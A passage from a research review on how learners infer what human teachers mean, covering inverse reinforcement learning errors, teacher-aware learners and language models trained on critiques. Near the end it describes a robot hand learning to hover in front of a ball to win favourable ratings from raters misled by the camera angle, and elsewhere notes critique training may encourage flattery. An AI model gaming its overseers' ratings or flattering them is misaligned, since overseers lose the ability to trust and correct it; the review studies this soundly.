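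Their experiments are therefore more informative than the bound. They simulated people who underestimated chance, were short-sighted, or were still learning to land a spacecraft in a video game. In each case, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of where these players were trying to land steadily improved as the researchers changed its model in steps from a near-perfect pilot to an imitation of the players. But these steps led straight towards an accurate model, which a designer's revisions might not do, and the learner had only one number to infer.

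*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly which errors in its model of the teacher a learner can tolerate and still correctly infer the best behaviour. A learner that assumes perfect choices can tolerate none. One that assumes noisy choices, as most literal learners do, can still infer the best behaviour if the person takes the best action most often in every situation. Someone who circles on safe tiles to make a point does not meet this condition. If this learner must also correctly rank all the worse ways of behaving, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong noise level. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for a model in which people value randomness in their own choices.

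Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct preferences. Adding γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation) to the reward, for any function Φ, doesn't change the behaviour of a person with discount factor γ. But if the learner thinks γ is 0.99 when it is really 0.98, the added terms don't fully cancel, and they leave a remainder of 0.01 · Φ. If Φ is 10,000 in some situation, the remainder is 100, which can outweigh the real reward. They also prove similar results for errors about how actions change the world and for small changes in behaviour of any kind.

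These statements concern the worst possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues describe a typical error under favourable conditions. Skalse and Abate object that the earlier study's distance measure can treat two rewards as close even when they rank behaviours in opposite order. Their own measure ignores the size of the reward, so it counts a reversed preference as a huge error even if the person barely cared. They also note that a smaller set of possible rewards could rule out the troublesome cases, provided it contains the true reward. The grid with coloured tiles had only eight possible rewards, which may partly explain why the literal learner did so well there.

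Some errors are much less harmful than others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a wrong noise level only rescales the reward, and that the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so small mistakes do little harm. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning a task. When the observer was wrong about a demonstrator's initial uncertainty, its errors were largest early and generally shrank as data came in.

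Mistakes about how people choose are more serious. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares several simulated biases and finds that treating them all as noise did far more harm than the biases themselves. A short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she hasn't seen a larger one further off, and the learner concludes that the small one is nearly as good as the large one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines learners that are wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper couldn't judge the cheaper product on its merits, a robot that doesn't know this may conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot takes her choice to be the worst option available and infers the opposite of what she wants.

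This last error is a particular risk for a teacher-aware learner because it draws conclusions from the demonstrations a teacher could have given but didn't. It also builds its model of the pedagogic teacher on its model of the literal one, so it makes the literal learner's assumptions about noise and foresight and more of its own.

### Making the learner easier to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest working on the second inequality in their ranking instead, by helping people teach a literal learner well. This would move the pair from U(T₀, L₀) up to U(T₁, L₀), and the learner wouldn't have to assume anything about its teacher. People would need to be able to predict how the learner reacts. Milli and Dragan did not test the idea, but earlier evidence supports it. People trained a short-sighted virtual dog about twice as often as a far-sighted one, and those who could see a program's current estimate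 steered it much better than those who couldn't. *Teaching is a Process* adds that cumbersome set-ups tire teachers and make them lose focus, so an easier interface may also improve what they provide.

Researchers who favour teacher-aware learners agree with part of this. Peltola and colleagues conclude from their results that a system should be understandable and predictable, because this helps the user and lets the system model her more accurately. A clearer interface might therefore raise the share of pedagogic teachers, which would also strengthen the case for a teacher-aware learner.

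Lazarski and Fernández Fisac disagree more fundamentally. In their blocks task, a person could understand the literal robot perfectly and still have no way to correct it. They therefore argue that a teacher-aware robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. They add that it is less overconfident than a literal robot.

This argument is compatible with the ranking, which compares fixed ways of teaching, because it concerns what a person can achieve after seeing how the robot reacts. The grid data don't test that. Those participants thought they were teaching another person, and they never saw what the learner concluded, so they couldn't adjust their demonstrations. The argument itself rests on calculations that assume people choose almost perfectly. A fair test would let the same people train both kinds of learner over several rounds.

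Until then, a designer can limit teacher-aware reading to tasks that suit it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm first checks whether every goal has its own signal that doesn't reduce the team's performance. If the algorithm reports failure, the designer could fall back on a literal reading. But the algorithm checks only the task, and a person may not use the signals even if they exist.

### Signs of a wrong reading

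A learner with the wrong teacher model still reaches an answer, and may look confident in it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the reward inferred under a wrong model of behaviour is still well defined but may not be the person's real one. A stable result therefore doesn't show that the learner has found the right reward.

A model of the teacher may be wrong if it gives the teacher's input a very low probability whatever the teacher wants. On the grid, adding 1% of the other formula to either pure formula made it fit people's paths far better. The fit multiplies the probabilities of all the moves, so a few moves that a pure formula gave almost no probability may account for most of its poor fit. A designer can simulate teachers from the model and check whether real people's input is much less probable than the simulated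 input. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot faced with a very improbable action would typically lose confidence and choose not to act.

Errors in the learner's confidence can also show which reading is wrong. When a literal learner has a pedagogic teacher, its conclusions are right more often than its probabilities imply, and the teacher may have to repeat a point she has already made clearly. When a teacher-aware learner has a literal teacher, later input overturns conclusions it had treated as settled. To measure these errors, the designer needs tasks with known answers to check whether about 90% of the conclusions the learner held with 90% confidence were correct.

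A learner that makes mistakes only when its teacher leaves something unsaid understands her words but is wrong about what her omissions mean. This was the pattern in *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), in which three language models from 2025 built block structures for two simulated speakers. Both speakers sometimes left out a colour or a number. One speaker's missing detail always matched the previous structure, but for the other, this guess was wrong in eight of the twelve incomplete instructions. When the instructions were complete, the models built more than 95% of structures correctly for either speaker.

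In a second version, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a clarifying question cost 5. Guessing is then worth less than asking if the guess has under a 75% chance of being right. A good player would therefore stop asking the first speaker and ask the second about every incomplete instruction:

| | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the unreliable speaker | Structures correct |
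|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this strategy. But in the first version, where they rated their confidence instead of asking questions, all three were less confident about incomplete instructions from the unreliable speaker. The difference was largest for GPT-5.1, which asked almost nothing in the later version. In a similar task, people who asked any questions did so on 37.1% of trials with the unreliable speaker and 27.5% with the other speaker, even though they never got a reply. The models' results suggest that a learner can detect that its reading is failing and still act on it, so the designer also has to specify what it should do next. With these payoffs, it should ask whenever its guesses about what a particular teacher left out have been right less than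 three quarters of the time.

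## Learning the teacher model from data

The teacher models described so far are formulas with a few numbers adjusted to fit a particular person. A designer who distrusts every formula could instead have the learner infer the teacher's habits from her behaviour. But that behaviour depends on her goals as well as her habits, and no amount of behavioural data is enough to separate the two.

### One behaviour, many explanations

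Suppose a teacher always walks on the pavement. Two explanations fit equally well:

| What she wants | How she acts on it | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To keep off the grass | Does whatever serves her goal | Takes the pavement |
| To walk on the grass | Does the opposite of what would serve her goal | Takes the pavement |

The second is absurd, but watching her on more lawns would never refute it, because both lines predict the same move every time.

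Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" for the rule that turns a person's goals into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the goal is. They assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations can't help. Whatever the learner then does for her, she could have a goal under which it does at least half as badly as the worst possible choice.

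Preferring the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest program that describes it, doesn't work either. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some empty explanations are simpler still, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. A realistic account has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue, but do not prove, that it needs a longer program than the empty ones.

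The learner needs at least one assumption about people that doesn't come from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. The literal learner assumes that people mostly choose the better action. This rules out the second line of the table, but it also makes the learner treat every bias as random error. The practical problem is to find a weaker assumption that still works.

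Knowing a person's bias can help a learner infer her preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a person stands near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person walks away whichever reward she prefers, so the learner can't infer her preference from her choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers.

### Learning a person's biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns goals into moves. They assumed the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who always does the opposite of what she wants also plans consistently. They therefore tried adding one of two further assumptions.

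The first is that the learner knows the person's goal in some of the tasks. In their test, the network learned to predict the person's moves from 7,000 mazes with the true rewards marked. For 1,000 new mazes, the learner kept the network fixed and adjusted its guess about the rewards until the predicted moves matched the real ones.

The other assumption is that the person plans almost perfectly. This learner is never given the true rewards. It trains the network on simulated perfect players, then adjusts the network and its estimates of the rewards together until they fit the person's moves. When Shah and colleagues skipped the training on simulated players, the learner earned only 2.6% of the available reward, the kind of failure Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem predicts.

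All twelve demonstrators were simulations. Six made no random errors, though five of them had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were the same characters with random errors added. The table gives the percentage of the best possible reward that each learner earned by acting on its conclusions:

| What the learner assumed | No random errors | Random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
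| Perfect choices | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Noisy choices | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Known goals in some tasks | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Nearly perfect planning | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Perfect choices, with exact planning instead of a network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the biases gave the best overall results, but when the demonstrators made no random errors, it was hardly better than assuming they chose perfectly. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows where it is, even if she takes an odd route.

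The last row shows the loss from using a network, which only approximates planning. Exact planning earned about nine points more with the error-free demonstrators, even though it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support that only for demonstrators who don't make random errors, because exact planning did very badly with those who do. Real teachers make errors, so the result is more favourable to learned models than the conclusion implies, although no real teacher will demonstrate 7,000 mazes.

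### What the data cost

A designer can give the teacher calibration tasks, in which the learner already knows the right answer and observes how she teaches it. Estimating one habit takes far less data than training a network. If a teacher ignores half of all mistakes, the learner could estimate that rate with a standard error of ten percentage points by making 25 deliberate mistakes. However, these tasks take up the teacher's time with things the learner already knows. The estimate also applies to later lessons only if she teaches them the same way, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

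Another option is to start from a model of many teachers and adapt it to each new one. In the study by Loftin and colleagues, 55% of volunteers but only 11% of paid workers responded mainly to right actions. Suppose such teachers ignore 90% of mistakes, everyone else ignores 10%, and a new teacher ignores one known mistake. A learner whose model comes from the volunteers should now be 92% sure that she responds mainly to right actions, while one whose model comes from the paid workers should be only 53% sure. A second ignored mistake raises the 53% to 91%. Adapting is therefore quick when the model already includes the right types of teacher. However, this approach requires data on many other teachers first, and the learner will misread a new teacher for longer if her habits match none of the types.

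The learner can also ask the teacher about her habits. This takes little effort, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people notice biases in themselves less than in others, and that the order of the questions changes what people say they value. In one experiment they describe, participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. A teacher can probably report whether she tends to comment on correct work, but she is much less reliable about how biased her judgements are.

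### Students trained on criticism

A language model gets some of these assumptions from its training text, which contains both what people did and what others thought they meant by it. Nobody has to write down a likelihood. Any model it has of the teacher is implicit in the network's weights, and further training can change it.

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, trained language models to make better use of a teacher's criticism. Each training conversation has four steps:

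1. The student attempts a maths problem, and a program checks its answer.
2. If the answer is right, the student gets a reward of 1 and the conversation ends.
3. If it is wrong, the teacher explains what went wrong without giving the answer away. The teacher can be the same model as the student, but it has privileged information, such as the correct solution.
4. The student tries again. If it runs out of turns, the reward is 0.

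The student is trained on these rewards with reinforcement learning. Because it can still earn the full reward after failing at first, it benefits from learning how to use criticism. Klissarov and colleagues also ran automatic checks for teachers revealing the answers, which flagged only 0.3% of cases.

They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on maths alone and tested it on other subjects, again with a teacher commenting on its mistakes. For comparison, they trained another copy by reinforcement learning on single answers, without any conversation:

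| Percentage solved | Original model | Trained on single answers | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini (linguistic puzzles) | 42 | 42.35 | 56 |
| Average | 31.93 | 31.86 | 38.86 |

Training on single answers made no difference on average, so the gain came from practice with criticism rather than extra maths. Two-thirds of the gain came from the linguistic puzzles.

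The transcripts suggest that training made the model more responsive to corrections. The original model often ignored a correction and repeated its answer word for word. In one conversation, the teacher told the trained student that a term didn't belong in its equation. The student checked the equation and thought it was correct, but then looked for a way the teacher could be right. It realised that it might have chosen the wrong scale, and with a different scale the term vanished. This resembles teacher-aware reading, because the student worked out what the remark meant by assuming that the teacher knew better. The same assumption would mislead it if the teacher were wrong, and Klissarov and colleagues raise the possibility that such training encourages flattery.

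They also tested the student on ten tasks without a teacher, and its average score rose by almost five points. Its biggest gain, from 53 to 72, was in a puzzle about sorting clues into groups. Its score for eliciting a user's preferences rose only from 29.3 to 32.5, and its score for recommending films hardly changed. Those two tasks depend on a person's wishes, so they should have shown the largest gains if the student had mainly learned to understand people.

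### Predicting the critique

Klissarov and colleagues then trained the student to predict the teacher's critiques as well as respond to them. The teacher could see the solution when writing the critiques, but the student had to predict them from the problem and its own failed attempt. After training, the student could criticise its own answer and then revise it.

With this training, the student improved more by criticising itself than with help from the privileged teacher. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that outside criticism during training keeps a model from repeatedly confirming its own mistakes through biased self-criticism. That could explain why self-correction works, but not why it works better than help from a teacher who has the answer. Perhaps the student knows how to fix the errors it finds itself, but may not know how to fix those the teacher points out.

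Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested critique prediction with a different goal. They wanted the student to answer correctly on the first try, with no teacher present. Their student, a small Llama model, learned to maximise

reward − λ · (average surprise at the teacher's critiques),

where the surprise is −log P(critique | problem, attempt) and λ sets how much prediction matters. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table gives the share of problems the student solved on its first attempt:

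| | Before training | Reward only | Reward and critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on another maths set | 37.6% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

Seeing critiques between attempts during training did not by itself improve the student's first answers to the logic puzzles, so the large gain on those puzzles required a method that made the student learn from the critiques, such as training it to predict them. Another such method trained the student to give its corrected answer on the first attempt. It reached 80.2% on the logic puzzles and did better than critique prediction at creative writing.

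Song and colleagues describe critique prediction as modelling the feedback provider, but they explain its benefit by what the student learns about the task. A student that solves 5.8% of its puzzles gets a reward about once in 17 attempts, and the failed attempts give it no information about what to change. A critique of each failed attempt identifies the mistake, so learning to predict critiques teaches the student which features of a problem matter, even if it learns nothing about the teacher.

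### A model of the teacher or of the task

In the teacher models described earlier, the likelihood of a remark depends on what the teacher wants. In both of these experiments, however, every teacher wanted a better answer, so a student can predict the critiques by learning to find mistakes, without representing the teacher's goals or habits.

Klissarov and colleagues' method makes this more likely. Their teacher knows the solution and the student doesn't. A student that modelled this teacher would represent that difference, but the training has the student predict the critiques as though the teacher had no privileged information. *Mind Modeling* (2026) sets a stricter standard: a system must keep several explicit hypotheses about a person's mental state, use them to explain her behaviour, and revise them over time. Critique prediction requires none of this. Klissarov and colleagues compare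 it to learning a model of the environment, which seems the better description.

An experiment could test whether a student has learned about teachers or only about mistakes. The student could train with several teachers, one of whom comments only on the first error, for example, while another cares more about clear writing than correct answers. If it has learned something about teachers, it should need only a few remarks from a new teacher to predict what she would say about the next attempt, and it should interpret her silence accordingly. A student that has learned only about mistakes would produce the same critique for every teacher.

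The teachers in both studies were also language models, which may not teach as people do. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* describes a way to compare the two. A model sees the route a learner took through a network of paths and reveals one path to help the learner find a better route. The researchers then check whether the model's choices fit a teacher who infers what the learner doesn't know or one who follows a simple rule, such as pointing out the path with the highest reward. If model teachers follow simple rules, a student trained on them has had no practice with teaching adapted to what it knows. It also hasn't had to deal with a person who stops commenting because she is tired.

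### Inferring why someone is teaching

The student in the maths conversations could safely assume that its teacher meant to help. A learner that takes advice from many people also has to judge their motives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this with a formula in which the speaker chooses what to say according to

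λ · (benefit to the listener) + (1 − λ) · (benefit to the speaker).

A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener, and one with λ = 0 cares only about herself. The researchers told language models that a stranger, a friend or someone else had recommended a product and had earned between nothing and $1,000 for doing so. Each model rated the speaker's trustworthiness, her incentive and the product's quality. For four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, the quality ratings correlated strongly with those the formula predicted from the other two ratings, with averages of 0.79 to 0.91. The correlations were lower, at 0.33 to 0.72, for three models trained to reason at length.

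On transcripts of 300 real YouTube sponsorship messages, the correlations fell below 0.2. Telling the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but only to 0.31 at best. The models could judge motives when the description stated them, but mostly failed to do so with ordinary speech. These models are all now at least a generation old, so newer ones may do better.

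Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, adapted this approach to teaching. In their model, a language tutor's input depends on whether she is teaching deliberately, how much she values long-term understanding over immediate success, and what she stands to gain. The learner averages over these possibilities when it interprets a correction. They implement this with a prompt that tells a language model to reason this way. They report a correlation of 0.958 with human judgements, compared with 0.943 for GPT-4o without the prompt, and a larger advantage on real teaching materials.

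These comparisons aren't reliable. Chen and colleagues' figures for ten models judging tutors match, to three decimal places, those Wu and colleagues published for product recommendations. The baseline figures from Chen's group for real teaching materials likewise match those for the YouTube messages. New tests on different tasks would not produce identical numbers, so the study has no valid baseline for evaluating its prompt.

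Its standard for a good learner is also questionable. In a cooperative setting, deliberate corrections changed GPT-4o's confidence less than answers it had seen by accident (0.42 against 0.65 when it reasoned step by step). The prompt widened the gap to 0.38 against 0.71, which Chen and colleagues count as an improvement. But when a teacher shares the learner's goal, her deliberate choices should be more informative than accidental evidence, as they were for the students who guessed rectangles from a teacher's points. Discounting deliberate advice makes sense when it comes from a salesperson, but a learner that does so whenever it notices teaching would lose the benefit of being teacher-aware.

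Language models may have the opposite bias when judging character. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that models trained to be helpful and harmless attributed kinder motives to a whistleblower than people did. They compared the models' ratings with estimates of each motive taken from the models' internal activity. For selfishness and intent to harm, the ratings and internal estimates were equally low, so the ratings did not conceal a harsher internal judgment. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the internal estimates. A learner with this bias might treat a careless or hostile correction as well meant, and a designer could not discover the whole problem by asking it about the teacher.

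### Keeping a profile of the person

Some agents instead keep their model of the person in writing, outside the network. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that models the developer. The second agent stores every past session, a summary of what the developer wanted and preferred in each, and an overall profile of her coding style and how she likes to communicate. During a task, the coding agent can query the second agent about what she probably means by a vague instruction. The second agent updates the profile after each session.

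Zhou and colleagues tested the pair on 500 programming problems with vague instructions. GPT-5 simulated the developers, using 15 profiles based on real sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, the pair solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for an agent without the partner. (Their introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.) On a similar test without individual profiles or past sessions, the difference was much smaller, 63.4% to 51.9%. Some of the simulated developers answered only one question at a time, or refused to answer if the agent asked too many. An agent that didn't account for this could have missed information it needed, so the size of the gain probably depends on how impatient the simulated developers were.

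Seventeen professional developers then used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 86% of its 174 suggestions, at least in part. Some suggestions were fairly generic, such as adding a test for a new function, and the study did not compare them with suggestions from an agent that knew nothing about the developer. The study therefore shows that developers welcomed the suggestions, but not how much the profile contributed to them.

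A written profile has a practical advantage over a model stored in a network's weights because a developer can read and correct it. This profile describes the teacher's goals, preferences and style. It omits what she believes the agent already knows, although that belief affects how much she explains.

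## Correcting what the teacher believes about the learner

A teacher moves on when she thinks the learner has understood a point and repeats herself when she thinks it hasn't. A learner that models this belief can tell her when the belief is wrong, or can allow for the error when it interprets her feedback. Showing her what the learner has learned takes less work than either and may be enough.

### What teachers get wrong

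People can often see that a machine is improving. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), 34 online participants watched videos of two simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table. Participants saw an early, a middle and a late stage of each robot's training and estimated how much of the task it had learned. Their estimates rose over time, and they noticed when one robot overtook the other.

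The participants were less accurate about how the robots learned. The cleaning robot was only updating the values of its moves by Q-learning, but one participant thought it had split the room into four quadrants. In an earlier set of nine interviews, an observer thought a similar program was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. Being asked about the robot's goals and knowledge may have encouraged such answers. The participants only watched, so the study doesn't show whether these ideas would have made them worse teachers.

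In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) measured errors of this kind during teaching. In their study, 150 people each had 25 rounds to teach a virtual robot a sudoku-like puzzle played with tokens that vary in shape, colour and size. In each round, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and typed what she meant to teach. The robot never saw the text and learned only from features that all three tokens shared or in which all three differed. For example, three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue".

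A language model matched the teacher's text to a list of concepts, and the system compared these with what the robot had learned:

mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned).

The mismatch was 1 if the robot learned nothing, or if the teacher wanted to teach "large" but showed three small tokens. But the formula misses one kind of failure. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher wants to convey different shapes and different colours, but two of her tokens have the same shape. The robot learns only about colours, which she did intend, so the formula gives 0. The paper gives 0.5, which would be right if the formula divided by the number of concepts she intended.

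One group of teachers got feedback that used this score, averaged over all rounds so far. A second group was told only whether the robot had learned anything in the last round, and a third got neither kind of feedback. The groups taught an average of 10.52, 9.54 and 8.88 concepts out of 13, respectively. The first group's lead over the third is clear, but its lead over the second is only just significant in a one-sided test and would not be significant in a two-sided one.

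The first group did not feel that they understood the robot any better. They rated their mental model of it 2.06 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. All three groups were very frustrated. Teachers could tell from the score that a lesson had gone wrong, but not why. People can therefore teach better even when they still report a poor understanding of the learner.

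### When the robot learns and when it seems to

A teacher may also be wrong about when the learner learns. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. They compared when each robot updated what it knew with when its teacher would have thought it did. They use a scale with four main levels, each of which can mislead a teacher in a different way:

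| Level | When the robot updates | What the teacher may wrongly think |
|---|---|---|
| No coupling | Never | That a responsive robot is learning |
| Singular | Once, after all the teaching | That each demonstration has had an effect before the next |
| Iterative | After each episode or part of the task | That a correction works immediately |
| Step | Continuously | That nothing has changed, until the change is large enough to see |

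In three of the studies, the robot didn't learn from the teaching, but its scripted gaze and movements suggested that it did. People exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help it, but this had no effect on its later behaviour. None of the 20 studies had a robot that learned purely by continuous updates.

A misleading cue can improve teaching. In another study in the review, the robot learned only after the last demonstration. When it moved to a new position between demonstrations, people considered it more important to vary what they showed, and the robot performed better. This may be because the movement made the robot look as if it was already learning, or because each new position called for a new demonstration.

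Dallas and colleagues took their 20 studies from the reference list of one earlier survey and did not attempt a systematic review. They also inferred what teachers perceived from how each robot signalled its updates, without asking the teachers. The review is therefore better evidence of how false beliefs can arise than of how common they are.

### A learner that addresses the false belief

Even a learner that talks to its teacher can mislead her if it chooses its words only to gain information. In their 2025 proposal, Callaghan and colleagues describe a robot that learns to sort cards into piles. It may say something about the third pile while the teacher is working on the first, or repeat a remark from the previous turn. Either can make the robot seem confused when it has almost learned the sorting rule, so she teaches it things it already knows.

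Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a learner meant to avoid this and tested it with people. The cards in their game have four features (colour, fill, number and shape), each with three values. A rule uses one feature to sort the cards into two bins. For example, red cards go in bin 1, blue cards go in bin 2, and green cards can go in either. There are 24 possible rules. The teacher places one card at a time, and the learner responds with a statement. The session ends when the teacher correctly decides that the learner has learned the rule.

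The green cards make the rule harder to teach than it looks. Suppose the teacher places only red cards in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, and varies the other features until it is clear that colour matters. Three rules still fit:

| Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Either bin |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Green |
| Red | Green | Blue |
| Green | Blue | Red |

To rule out the last two, she has to put a green card in each bin. A teacher who thinks of the rule as "red here, blue there" may never do this, and may think the learner has learned the rule long before it has.

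The learner keeps several candidate models of its teacher, which differ in how biased she is. After each card, it goes through four steps:

1. It updates its own probabilities for the rules.
2. For each candidate teacher, it works out what she would now think those probabilities are.
3. It gives more weight to the candidates that predicted the card she actually placed.
4. It compares its own beliefs with the beliefs she probably attributes to it, and decides what to say.

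The framework for this is an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, in which the unknown state of the world includes another agent's beliefs. Finding the best plan over many future turns in such a process takes an enormous amount of computation. Callaghan and colleagues use the framework only to track beliefs.

The learner models two biases in its teacher. The first is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles what one has in mind. A teacher who relies on it overestimates how much the learner gains from cards that look like the rule, such as another red card. The second is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for what fits one's expectations. A teacher with this bias expects to hear about red and blue, and may give little weight to a remark about diamonds. The learner represents both biases with the same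 calculation, but the heuristic distorts what the teacher thinks the learner infers from her cards, while confirmation bias distorts what she infers from the learner's statements.

The learner normally makes one confidence statement about whatever it would gain most from clarifying, starting with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if". If it detects that the teacher has a false belief about what it knows, it first says what it thinks the teacher is trying to teach. For example, it might say, "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape ..."

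To decide whether to correct a teacher's belief, the learner compares p, the probability it gives a feature, with q, the probability a candidate teacher thinks the learner gives it. It calculates p · q · |p − q| for each candidate and averages the results using the candidates' weights. Suppose the learner gives "shape" a probability of 0.5. A biased candidate with a weight of 0.8 thinks the figure is 0.9, and an unbiased one with a weight of 0.2 correctly thinks it is 0.5. The score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0 = 0.144, and the learner sends a correction if this exceeds a threshold that the researchers chose by trial. Swapping p and q gives the same score, so the learner can also send a correction when a teacher underestimates its probability, though the message is worded for overestimates.

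In simulation, the learner correctly identified a biased teacher with probability 0.99. It was still correcting her after 31 cards, whereas an unbiased teacher finished soon after the seventh card.

### Separating timing from content

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, after removing three who had misunderstood the task and two whose interface had failed. Everyone taught three learners, in varying order, and could earn up to a dollar extra for stopping as soon as the learner knew the rule. All three learners usually made one confidence statement per card. They differed in when they made two statements, and in what those were:

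| Learner | The two statements | When it makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | What it thinks she is teaching, then a confidence statement | When its model detects a false belief |
| Timed control | Two confidence statements | When the second-order model would have detected one |
| Random control | Two confidence statements | At random |

Without the controls, any advantage of a second-order learner could have come from saying more. The timed control differs from the second-order learner only in what it says, and the random control differs from the timed control only in when it says it. The researchers measured how informative each card was as a fraction of the most informative card the teacher could have placed.

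To isolate timing, they looked at cards that followed a single statement, since all three learners gave the same kind of feedback there. Teachers placed more informative cards with the second-order learner (p < 0.0006) and the timed control (p < 0.025) than with the random control. But this result may partly reflect which cards were compared. The two timed learners made a single statement only when the model detected no false belief, so the teacher was probably already teaching well at those moments. The random control made single statements whether or not the teacher was teaching well.

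To isolate the effect of the statements' content, the researchers looked at cards that followed two statements. The second-order learner's teachers placed more informative cards than those of either control (p < 0.003 for both). The comparison with the timed control is stronger because the same model chose when each learner made statements. The random control could make two statements at the very start, when informative cards are easy to find, so the researchers excluded its data from before the third card. By then, the other two learners had typically begun to make two statements.

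The effect on whole sessions was weaker. Teachers placed fewer cards before successfully ending a session with the second-order learner than with the timed control (p < 0.044), but the test across all three learners was not significant. Session length, teachers' thinking time per card and the number of cards they placed after the learner knew the rule did not differ significantly.

Teachers rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful (3.62) than that of either control (3.14 each). They were no more confident that it was learning than with the controls, and many could not tell the three learners apart. This raises a worry about steering people without their knowledge (discussed in the next section). Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the game was too simple to show larger benefits.

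Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, studied a game that involved no teaching. A person and a program each headed for one of two goals and scored only if they reached matching ones. Among 400 people in five groups, those whose program accounted for how they would interpret its moves scored highest. In a separate test, people who watched ordinary programs move guessed the programs' goals correctly only 55 to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. If teachers' beliefs about a learner are this noisy, the learner can estimate them only roughly. People guessed better when Yu and colleagues trained programs to move in ways that made their goals clearer, so a learner may be able to prevent some false beliefs by acting more clearly.

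### Reinterpreting the teacher's feedback

A learner can also leave a teacher's false belief uncorrected and account for it when interpreting the teacher's feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose this for cases where people rate the behaviour of AI systems that they can't fully observe or understand. The raters' beliefs are about what the system did, not what it knows, so a first-order model is enough.

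The main example comes from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People rated its behaviour from video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. Their favourable ratings taught the hand to hover there instead of grasping the ball.

Suppose a teacher rates two clips, and in both of them the hand only hovers:

| Camera | What she believes | Her rating |
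|---|---|---|
| In front | 80% grasping, 20% hovering | 8 |
| To the side | Certainly hovering | 0 |

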